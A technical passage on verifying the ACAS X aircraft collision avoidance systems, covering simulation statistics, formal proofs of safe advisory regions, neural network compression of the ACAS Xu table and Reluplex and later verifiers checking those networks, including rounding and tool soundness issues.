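A lower risk ratio is better. Earlier simulations estimated that TCAS cuts the collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125) when one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 (a risk ratio of about 0.016) when both carry it and their pilots obey it.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results that MIT Lincoln Laboratory presented to RTCA. The results compare TCAS with a late development version of ACAS Xa.

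| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC probability, Lincoln Laboratory encounter model | 5,956,128 | 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ |
| NMAC probability, largest set | 75,173,906 | 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ |
| NMAC probability, a much riskier set | 100,000 | 4.106 × 10⁻² | 1.873 × 10⁻² |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 |
| Reversed advisories | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 |

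ACAS Xa roughly halved the alerts and was also safer, which is impressive because these two aims usually conflict. But it still had a near mid-air collision in about one of every 2,800 encounters in the largest set. The improvement varied from 17 to 54 per cent between sets, so it depends a good deal on which encounters the simulator draws.

Flight tests could check the simulator but were too few to measure such small probabilities. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters, keeping the aircraft safely apart, and used the data to correct its models. A later nine-month evaluation with airline pilots led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

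### Searching for failures

Most randomly simulated encounters end safely, so Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to look for NMACs directly. An ordinary simulation draws the pilots' intended manoeuvres at random from the encounter model, whereas in adaptive stress testing a learning algorithm chooses them. The algorithm receives a large reward if the aircraft have an NMAC, and otherwise a penalty that grows with how far apart they stayed. It also receives more reward for manoeuvres that the encounter model rates as likely. Over thousands of attempts, it moves towards the most probable ways for the system to fail.

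They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft that both carried a prototype of ACAS Xa, known as run 13, and found NMACs in 18. The starting positions already favoured an NMAC, and the search algorithm steered each flight towards one, so 18 per cent is not an estimate of how often the system fails. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters.

In one failure, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot therefore began climbing from below the other aircraft, and the system reversed its advisory too late. Other failures involved unusually fast turns, or pilots who first manoeuvred against the advisory. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures that begin with a bad measurement. The team reported its findings to the developers, who used them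 to assess the remaining risk and improve the design.

### A proved safe region

While the developers simulated encounters, a group at Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University worked on a proof with FAA funding. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes the method and applies it to run 13, the version that Lee and colleagues searched. The group modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, here the advisories.

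The proof covers the vertical advisories of ACAS Xa but not the turn advisories of ACAS Xu. It assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the ownship does not turn, and that the system knows both positions and speeds exactly. It also assumes that the pilot starts obeying within a set delay and accelerates vertically at no less than a set rate, usually a quarter of gravity. Within those limits, the pilot may respond in any way the advisory allows.

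For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, a set of intruder positions from which no NMAC can follow if the pilot obeys. Suppose the ownship is climbing at speed v when the system orders a climb of at least c. A pilot who responds immediately, but no harder than required, accelerates at a. After t seconds the ownship has gained a height of

- H(t) = vt + ½at², while it is still accelerating
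- H(t) = ct − (c − v)²/(2a), once it has reached speed c.

Every other permitted response takes the ownship at least this high. An intruder in level flight, at horizontal distance r and height h above the ownship's starting altitude and closing at speed s, is therefore in the safe region if, at every moment t,

|r − st| > 500 feet, or h < H(t) − 100 feet.

In one example, an ownship is in level flight and an intruder 4,000 feet away is closing at 200 feet per second. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally after 17.5 seconds, by which time the ownship has climbed at least 399 feet. The advisory is safe if the intruder is less than 299 feet above the ownship's starting altitude. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the ownship loses 125 feet of that climb and the limit drops to 174 feet.

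A proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera establishes that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) can occur if every advisory keeps to its safe region. The proof covers infinitely many flight paths and does not depend on the table's contents, so it remains valid when the developers revise the scores. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later allowed the intruder to change direction or vertical speed within limits. They proved conditions under which the ownship has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, whatever the intruder does within those limits.

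### Where the table conflicted with the theorem

The theorem gave Jeannin and colleagues an independent standard for judging each advisory, which the simulations lacked. They checked the table against this standard at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. They counted a counterexample only if the table's advisory fell outside its safe region and another advisory would have been safe.

With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3 per cent of the points, about 15 billion, were counterexamples. The other 97.7 per cent included states in which no advisory met the safety condition, so not all of them were safe. The percentage also depends on which states are included in the total. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar number of counterexamples among the 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force, which is nearly 8 per cent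 of those states. Neither percentage measures how often the system would give bad advice in flight, because the grid gives rare and common situations equal weight.

In one conflict that is easy to check by hand, the ownship is climbing at 33 feet per second. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, descending at 25 feet per second and closing horizontally at 200. If neither pilot does anything, the ownship climbs through the intruder's altitude while they are still almost 2,000 feet apart. When it passes over the intruder after 20 seconds, it is 560 feet higher. But the table's advisory was "do not climb". If the pilot obeys immediately, the ownship levels off 68 feet above its starting altitude, and the intruder descends to 100 feet above that same altitude. They pass 32 feet apart, so the advisory has created an NMAC.

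The developers had already found this behaviour in their own simulations and were correcting it in a later version. They traced a similar conflict to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and began improving those estimates because of the comparison with the proof.

Many other conflicts turned out to be harmless. The theorem required each advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it indefinitely, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second. It often starts with a mild advisory to avoid disturbing the pilot and strengthens it only if necessary. When the developers turned counterexamples into simulated encounters, the complete system resolved many of them this way.

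Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, under which an advisory counts as safe if a later one can still correct it. The number of counterexamples fell from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration. The remaining ones are more worrying, because the initial advisory may put the aircraft in a position that no later advisory can correct. In one, both aircraft were descending and the table's advisory was to maintain the descent. The strongest descent available afterwards could not get the ownship clear of the intruder, but an immediate climb would have. The group turned such cases into further test encounters and shared them with the developers.

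In 2015 the group was also discussing with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X. They could have added a heavy penalty for unsafe advisories to the original calculation, checked each advisory in flight and replaced it if necessary, or added a new online cost. Any of these might have produced more alerts, which the developers were trying to reduce.

The comparison itself was a test, as Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge. It covered the grid points but not the states between them, where ACAS Xa blends the scores of neighbouring points and can choose an advisory that is best at none of them. It also left out the online costs. The simulations included both the blending and the online costs, as well as manoeuvring intruders, but they sampled at most 75 million encounters.

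Katz and colleagues describe how ACAS X gained acceptance. RTCA and EUROCAE committees reviewed its safety and alerting performance, and evaluators outside the design team assessed it further. The proof seems to have served mainly as advice to the designers, not as evidence for certification credit.

### Compressing the table into networks

The turn table of ACAS Xu posed a different problem because of its size. The original calculation produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version 180 times smaller, which still had 120 million states. With five scores per state and four bytes per score, it needed about 2.4 gigabytes. They considered anything below 120 megabytes suitable for older avionics computers. This matters because certifying new hardware is slow and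 expensive. Memory is still scarce. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite a recent flight management computer with 512 megabytes.

Simpler compression had worked for an earlier version of the ACAS Xa table but could not shrink the table of turn advisories enough. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table's in more than 6 per cent of states. Julian and colleagues then trained a neural network to calculate the five scores from the seven inputs. It took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size.

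Unlike the developers of most learned components, the network's developers had the desired answer for every grid point. Small errors could still change the advisory. If the table scores a left turn at −10.0 and a right turn at −10.2, a network that calculates −10.3 and −10.1 is off by only 0.3 and 0.1, yet it picks the opposite turn. The developers therefore gave a heavier penalty to errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. The network reproduced 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories with the usual training method, and 90 to 94 per cent with the new penalty.

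Across all states, including the many where no turn is needed, the network differed from the table in 2.02 per cent, which is still about 2.4 million grid points.

### Comparing the networks with the table

In the first comparison, Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise. The probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network, which also gave fewer alerts and reversals. But the network took 50 times as long to calculate an advisory, too slow for an aircraft computer that may have to track 30 intruders.

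They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one has to run for any given state. They also updated the table to reduce split advisories, in which the system announces that the conflict is over and then has to order another turn. The second comparison used 10 million encounters.

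| Version | NMAC probability | Alert | Reversal | Split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 67.05% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.68% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| After removing a sudden jump from the scores | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 60.98% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| After also allowing for online costs in training | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.13% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

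The first attempt had 25 per cent more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table. One cause was a penalty that began abruptly at certain distances, an abrupt change that a small network has difficulty reproducing. The researchers removed this penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output. The special training penalty had also widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest so much that online costs could no longer change the choice. To correct this, they retrained the networks on the advisories that the table gave after these costs were applied.

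The final networks were slightly faster than the table and did better on every measure except reversals, which rose by about a sixth. Their safety advantage is too small to mean much. If every encounter is weighted equally, the probabilities correspond to 1,472 NMACs with the table and 1,451 with the networks, a difference of 21 in 10 million encounters. The results support the conclusion that the networks performed about as well as the table on average. The comparison did not include unprotected aircraft, so it does not provide a risk ratio.

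Julian and colleagues recognised that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and suggested using Reluplex, a tool for proving properties of neural networks. Bak and Tran later analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion and found collisions even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight.

The published standards use tables. DO-385 specifies ACAS Xa, and manufacturers can seek FAA approval for equipment that implements it under an order called TSO-C219. DO-386 specifies ACAS Xu, with about 5 gigabytes of tables. RTCA (2021) recorded the completion of DO-386 in its committee minutes. The neural networks reproduce an early prototype of ACAS Xu and are not part of either standard, so any result about them concerns a research system that no authority has approved.

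## Property checks on the ACAS Xu neural networks

Simulating the 45 small networks could not rule out an absurd advisory on some untested input, such as "clear of conflict" with an intruder straight ahead. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to settle such questions for every input. (Guy Katz, the lead author, is not the Katz of the collision-avoidance survey.) Their program, also called Reluplex, takes a written property and either proves it or finds an input that violates it.

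### How Reluplex decides a property

As in the altimeter network, each hidden neuron outputs max(0, u), where u is its weighted sum. This function is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. When u is positive, the neuron is active and outputs u. When u is negative, the neuron is inactive and outputs zero. The output is a linear function of u in either state, so the only difficulty is not knowing which state each neuron is in. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states.

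A network with three hidden neurons and one input is enough to show the method:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.500) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502), for x from 0 to 1.

The output f(x) is zero except between x = 0.500 and x = 0.502, where it rises to 0.001 at x = 0.501 and falls back to zero. The property that f(x) never exceeds 0.0005 is therefore false, but it fails only for x between 0.5005 and 0.5015, a thousandth of the input range.

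A tester who tries x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 gets zero every time, so the property appears to hold. Random tests do a little better. Each one misses the violation with probability 0.999, so 1,000 of them all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Reducing that to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 tests, which is still practical. But an ACAS Xu network has five inputs. A fault that spans a thousandth of each input's range fills only 10⁻¹⁵ of the input space, and a million billion random tests would all miss it with probability of about 0.37.

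Reluplex begins by negating the property. It looks for an x between 0 and 1 with f(x) greater than 0.0005. To do so it writes down the sum entering each neuron (u₁ = x − 0.500, u₂ = x − 0.501, u₃ = x − 0.502), the output (y = v₁ − 2v₂ + v₃), and the rule that each v equals max(0, u). Without that last rule the problem would contain only linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method solves quickly. The most direct way to handle the rule is to split the problem into cases:

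- Neuron 1 is inactive. Then x is at most 0.500, the other two neurons are inactive as well, and y = 0. This case contains no violation.
- Neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 inactive. Then x lies between 0.500 and 0.501, neuron 3 is inactive, and y = x − 0.500. Any x above 0.5005 violates the property. At x = 0.501, for example, y = 0.001.

The search can stop there, and Reluplex returns SAT (satisfiable) with the counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on x = 0.501.

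Now suppose the limit had been 0.001, which f never exceeds. In the case with only neuron 1 active, y is at most 0.001, so the search has to go on through the remaining cases:

- Neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 inactive. Then x lies between 0.501 and 0.502, and y = 0.502 − x, which is again at most 0.001.
- All three neurons are active. Then x is at least 0.502 and y = 0.

Three neurons have eight combinations of states, but only these four can occur, and each contradicts the condition that y be greater than 0.001. The answer is therefore UNSAT (unsatisfiable), meaning that no counterexample exists and the property holds for every x from 0 to 1, including those between the points of any grid.

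With 300 neurons, splitting on every one would take too long, so Reluplex delays splitting for as long as it can. It lets a neuron's two values be inconsistent temporarily, then repairs them. In the example, the solver might begin by setting y and v₁ to 0.0006 while u₁ is still 0. That breaks the rule for neuron 1, since max(0, 0) is not 0.0006. Reluplex then raises u₁ to 0.0006, which moves x to 0.5006. All the constraints now hold, so the solver has found a counterexample without splitting.

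In the ACAS Xu runs, Reluplex split on a neuron only after five such repairs. It also kept tightening the limits on each sum, because a neuron whose sum can no longer be negative needs no split. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the tighter limits often made it unnecessary to split the rest. These techniques don't help in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially on some networks.

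### Ten properties on 45 networks

In a first trial, Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers had four hours for each of eight simple problems about two of the networks. Of the general-purpose solvers, two solved none, two solved two each, and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

The ten properties were much harder to check. In these networks, the lowest score marks the recommended advisory, the reverse of the convention in the earlier examples. Some properties apply to only one network, and therefore to only one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

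| Property | Claim | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all | 8 hours |
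| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder very near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 hours |
| 7 | 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Same 100 seconds, previous advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
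| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 hours |

The checks covered 171 combinations of property and network. Reluplex proved that the property held in 130 of them, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. This took about ten days of computing time, not counting the timeouts.

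The formal definitions are narrower than the short descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies only to intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.5 degrees of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, with both aircraft near the top of their speed range. Together, these conditions cover about one forty-millionth of a network's input space. Property 4 fixes the intruder's relative heading at exactly zero, so its proof does not apply if the heading differs by even a tenth of a degree. Only property 7 covers the complete input range of its network, and Reluplex could not prove or disprove it.

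The chosen situations are also odd ones for judging safety. Under property 3, the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second and meet in less than a second, far too late for a turn of 3 degrees per second to help. Under property 5, the intruder is at most 400 feet away, already within the 500-foot horizontal threshold for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Property 1 limits only one advisory's score, which does not determine the advisory chosen, because another may score lower. Proving all ten properties would not show whether the networks prevent collisions, but they are sensible sanity checks, and a network that failed property 3 would be hard to trust.

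### Small changes to the input

Reluplex can also check whether a small change in the input could change the advisory. A network is locally robust at a point x, for a distance δ, if it gives the same advisory for every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. Katz and colleagues tested one network for local robustness at five arbitrary points.

| Point | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
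|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes (135) | Changes (239) | Changes (24) | Same (609) | Same (57) |
| 2 | Same (5,880) | Same (1,167) | Same (285) | Same (57) | Same (5) |
| 3 | Same (863) | Same (436) | Same (99) | Same (53) | Same (1) |
| 4 | Changes (2) | Changes (977) | Changes (1,168) | Same (656) | Same (7) |
| 5 | Same (14,560) | Same (4,344) | Same (1,331) | Same (221) | Same (6) |

The distances have no units. If the developers scaled each input to a range of length 1, which is common practice, then δ = 0.025 allows the distance to the intruder to change by about 1,500 feet and each angle by 9 degrees. In that case, the network would have kept its advisory at all five points under quite large changes. Proofs take much longer as δ increases, and at point 5 the time rose from six seconds to four hours.

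A change of advisory is not necessarily a fault, because the right advisory has to switch from left to right somewhere. A point near that boundary cannot be robust for a large δ, so someone has to choose an acceptable δ for each point, as the Reluplex paper notes. The paper also defines a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of the network on neighbouring inputs anywhere in the input space. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and Reluplex could check it only for small networks.

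### Reading the violations

In the 35 violations of property 2, the network ranks "clear of conflict" below all four turns even though the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and flying at no more than 36 knots. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which would mean that the fault lay in the property and not in the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and all 36 networks in this check are for situations where the previous advisory was a turn.

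That is plausible, and it fits what Moy and Ledinot observed about conventional software, where the errors that survive into service tend to be in the requirements. But a preference for the previous turn explains only why that turn beats "clear of conflict", not why the other three turns beat it too. Perhaps all five scores are nearly equal at such distances, so their order means little. The sequence of events would also make a certifier uneasy, because a proof of the remaining requirements is worth less if an applicant can withdraw a requirement whenever the network violates it. The applicant would need a reason for the change that does not depend on the network's behaviour.

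The team treated only the violation of property 8 as a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advisory was neither of the two allowed and differed from the lookup table's. Katz and colleagues write that this confirmed a discrepancy that "had also been seen in simulations", and that the developers would retrain the network to remove it. The study therefore does not show that proof caught a fault that simulation had missed.

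The study shows that a program can prove statements about every input in a continuous region for a network of realistic size. No number of simulated encounters could have established those 130 results. The program also found an exact input that triggers the fault, which is useful for retraining. In principle, simulation is not enough because faulty inputs may lie between the samples, as the three-neuron example shows, but the paper gives no example of this happening in ACAS Xu.

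More recent results suggest that most of the violations are easy to find without proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round of a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. The round included the ten ACAS Xu properties, with the first four extended to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 combinations of property and network. The property holds in 139 of them and fails in 47. One entrant, SobolBox, found 42 of the 47 violations without using the network's internal structure. It samples inputs spread evenly over the region and then searches near those that produced the most extreme outputs.

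The five violations that it missed are a reason to use the other methods, though someone would have to examine them to learn whether any matters for safety. Some of the 47 violations may well not matter. In 2017 the team excluded three networks from properties 3 and 4. These networks are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft has at least a minute before losing vertical separation. "Clear of conflict" may be a reasonable advisory in those cases, but the competition still counts it as a violation.

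### What verifiers can handle now

Three tools in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186 combinations of network and property, including the five that timed out in 2017, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. In 2017, property 6 alone took 50 hours.

The best tools now rely mainly on calculating bounds instead of the simplex method. For a given range of inputs, they calculate bounds for each neuron, layer by layer, through to the output. They run these calculations in large batches on graphics processors. If the bounds are too loose to decide the property, the tool splits the problem and tries again. In the three-neuron example, adding up the largest possible positive terms for x between 0 and 1 gives an upper bound of 0.998, which is too loose to be useful. For x between 0.500 and 0.501, the same calculation gives 0.001, which is exact.

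The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 weights and other parameters each, while the largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. Size does not reliably predict how hard a network is to check, though, as these results from Ladner and colleagues show.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
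| Generators of images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers from the CORA group | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Larger image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of inputs that can vary and the width of their ranges both matter a great deal. Organisers also deliberately choose hard cases. For the image classifiers with 100 classes, they removed the pictures that a simple method could verify. In another set, the proposer trained classifiers to be robust and picked many cases that a leading tool had failed to settle in up to 1,000 seconds. The best entrant settled 38 of the 60 cases.

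Full verification of a stated property is now routine for networks with a handful of physical inputs, such as distances and speeds. Verification of an image network typically establishes only whether the answer stays the same when every pixel of one particular picture changes by a tiny amount.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

It is not obvious which version of the network these proofs describe. The formulas above use real numbers, which can have unlimited digits, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Rounding affects both the tool that searches for the proof and the network running on the aircraft.

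Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the calculation. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a neuron adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, subtracts 100 and applies the ReLU. If the computer adds from left to right, each sum rounds to 100, and the output is 0. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total of 100.8 rounds to 101, and the output is 1. The exact answer is 0.8. Real computers keep many more digits, but a large network performs millions of such additions, and different processors and software libraries perform them in different orders.

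Reluplex calculates in floating point because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower and a large network can need millions of simplex steps. To limit the rounding error, the team measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations from the originals if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. Most runs needed at most two rebuilds. The team acknowledged that this raised confidence but did not guarantee soundness. They proved that the method is sound, but the program that produced the 130 proofs is not strictly so. DO-333 makes the same distinction between method and program for conventional code, and leaves the soundness of the program to tool qualification.

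An error of 10⁻⁶ hardly matters for ordinary purposes, but an attacker can exploit rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents an efficient search for images that a network misclassifies even though a verifier has ruled this out. The attack targets complete verifiers, which can in principle decide every property. The same approach works against CROWN, an incomplete verifier from which α,β-CROWN was developed, if the attacker can also alter the network's structure or weights.

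Aircraft manufacturers do not try to fool their own tools, so such attacks are weak evidence of how often a proof would be wrong by accident. They do show that rounding errors can change a verdict. The remedy proposed there is to model the floating-point details of both the verifier and the deployed network, or to use networks that calculate in whole numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) goes further and argues that even a verifier with no errors of its own checks the wrong model, because its proofs are about the full-precision model, which nobody runs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for robustness certificates.

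Competition organisers have run into the same difficulty. Until 2026 they accepted counterexamples that met the conditions to within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could therefore prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Under the new rules the input must meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to mark other tools' proofs wrong. They concede that this is a compromise, since their reference run is itself a floating-point calculation.

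### Verifiers with mistakes in them

Ordinary programming errors may be a bigger danger than rounding. A wrong UNSAT result is hard to catch because the counterexample may be unknown. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to have known counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss, so a verifier that claims a proof on such a problem must be wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in three well-established tools: α,β-CROWN (which later won the 2026 competition), NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The organisers included a version of the benchmark in the 2025 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that every problem in it has a counterexample, so any UNSAT answer probably indicates a bug.

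In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The highest total, 955, came from an unfinished tool whose developer blamed a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The published totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. This matters for certification because a false proof could make a dangerous network appear safe, while a faulty counterexample only wastes an engineer's afternoon. Even on the much-studied ACAS Xu problems, three tools were penalized for their answers.

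When tools disagree, the scoring method requires the one that claims a violation to produce a counterexample. It can't detect the error if every tool wrongly reports that a property holds. Three tools agree on the 139 ACAS Xu proofs, which is reassuring, but their agreement would be weaker evidence if they shared methods or code.

Vibecheck is an especially hard case for deciding whether to trust a tool. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and it took second place with no incorrect answers in the main results. An authority inspecting its development would find little resembling a conventional record.

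### Proofs that a smaller program can check

As with the model checker Kind 2, an authority could rely on a small proof checker instead of the verifier. Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking an UNSAT answer requires a longer document, called a proof certificate.

To certify that f(x) never exceeds 0.001 in the three-neuron example, the tool records the tree of splits, which ends in four cases, and a short calculation for each case that exposes the contradiction. In the case where only neuron 1 is active, the calculation would add the equation y = x − 0.500 to the limit x ≤ 0.501. This gives y ≤ 0.001, which contradicts the requirement that y be greater than 0.001. The checker only has to confirm that the splits leave no gap and that each addition is correct. A theorem called the Farkas lemma guarantees that such a calculation exists for every contradictory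 set of linear inequalities, in the form of a list of multipliers that combine the inequalities into an obvious falsehood.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou and a simple program to check them. Marabou reported UNSAT on 113 test problems. The checker showed that some of the certificates were incorrect, although the UNSAT answers were right. The certificates did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the main search. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the proof mode still worked with only some of the tool's features.

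The checker then has to be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) observes that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it has some of the weaknesses it is supposed to guard against. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement called Imarabou. Imandra is a programming language and a theorem prover, so its users can write the checker and prove that it accepts only valid certificates. Proving the checker correct is a far smaller task than proving a verifier correct when the verifier is full of optimisations for speed.

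Certificate size is the main obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a certificate grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Reluplex made 548,496 splits to prove property 6 on one network. A full record of that search would have ended in about half a million cases, each with its own calculation. A computer can check that many, but larger networks could produce records too big to store. Ladner and colleagues call compulsory certificates for UNSAT answers a longer-term goal of the competition.

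### From the proved model to the code that flies

A proof about the trained network must still hold for the version translated for the avionics computer. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues ask how to show that the translation preserves the network's properties. They work at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research laboratory.

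They distinguish four levels of detail for describing a network. The first is mathematics over the real numbers, which is what most verifiers analyze. The second adds the number format, such as 32-bit floating point, including what happens when a result is too large for it. The third also fixes the order of every addition and multiplication. The fourth specifies how the processor carries out these operations, down to its registers and rounding. Two versions that match at the fourth level give bit-for-bit identical results, but achieving this means reproducing every detail of the training software's arithmetic on a very different computer.

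Valot and colleagues therefore allow a small difference but limit its size. Suppose the network's error on the test data must never exceed R. If the trained model's largest error is E, and the version on the aircraft differs from the trained model by at most ε, then the aircraft version's error is at most E + ε, so the translation is acceptable as long as ε is no more than R − E. They derive similar margins for other measures of accuracy, such as the average error.

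One of their two examples is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error was 0.55, well under the limit of 1.0. The tightest margin was on a measure of how closely the estimates follow the true values, where the network scored 0.841 and needed 0.83. This allowed an ε of only 0.008. On a PowerPC processor designed for embedded systems, the 32-bit version differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007, thousands of times less than allowed. On an ordinary server, a 16-bit floating-point version also passed, with a difference of 0.003, but a version using 12-bit whole numbers failed, with a difference of 0.02.

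These results suggest that rounding is a minor problem for a network of this kind if the manufacturer keeps to 32 bits. But the team measured ε on 4,288 test inputs and left a sound proof of the bound to future research. They also found that ONNX, the file format they use, sometimes lacks critical details in its definitions of operations and does not define what happens when a number goes out of range. Because of these gaps, a verifier and a code generator could process the same file differently. The verification competition also uses ONNX.

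A proof about the trained network can still apply on the aircraft computer if it includes a margin. Property 3, for example, requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. If every score on the aircraft computer is within ε of the trained model's score for all inputs in the region, rounding can at worst lower the score for "clear of conflict" by ε and raise the best turn's score by ε. The property then holds on the aircraft if, for every input in the region, some turn scores more than 2ε below "clear of conflict" in the trained model. This stronger property is no harder to write down, because its negation is still a set of linear inequalities. The 2017 properties had no such margin, and the applicant would still have to prove ε for the whole region instead of measuring it on a test set.

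## Do the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions? Closed-loop verification

Even a proof with a margin for rounding covers only one advisory at a time. A collision avoidance system issues a new advisory every second while both aircraft keep moving, so its safety depends on the whole sequence of advisories.

A network can satisfy a proved property with every advisory and still steer an aircraft into a collision. Suppose an engineer has proved that the network always orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead. The network could still alternate each second between strong left and strong right turns. The aircraft would swing three degrees to one side and back, and fly almost straight into the intruder. For this reason, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the Reluplex properties sanity checks.

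In ACAS Xu, the latest advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs next. When the aircraft are at the same altitude, only the advisory changes, so the system switches among five networks. When their altitudes are converging, the time changes too, so the system also uses the other 40. A proof about one network does not cover this switching.

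Closed-loop verification treats the networks and the moving aircraft as a single system. It may suit certification because it starts from the system's purpose and needs no low-level requirements. In *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*, Claviere (2020) made this case for the manufacturer Collins Aerospace and proposed modelling the whole system and analysing every state it can reach.

### Working backwards from a collision

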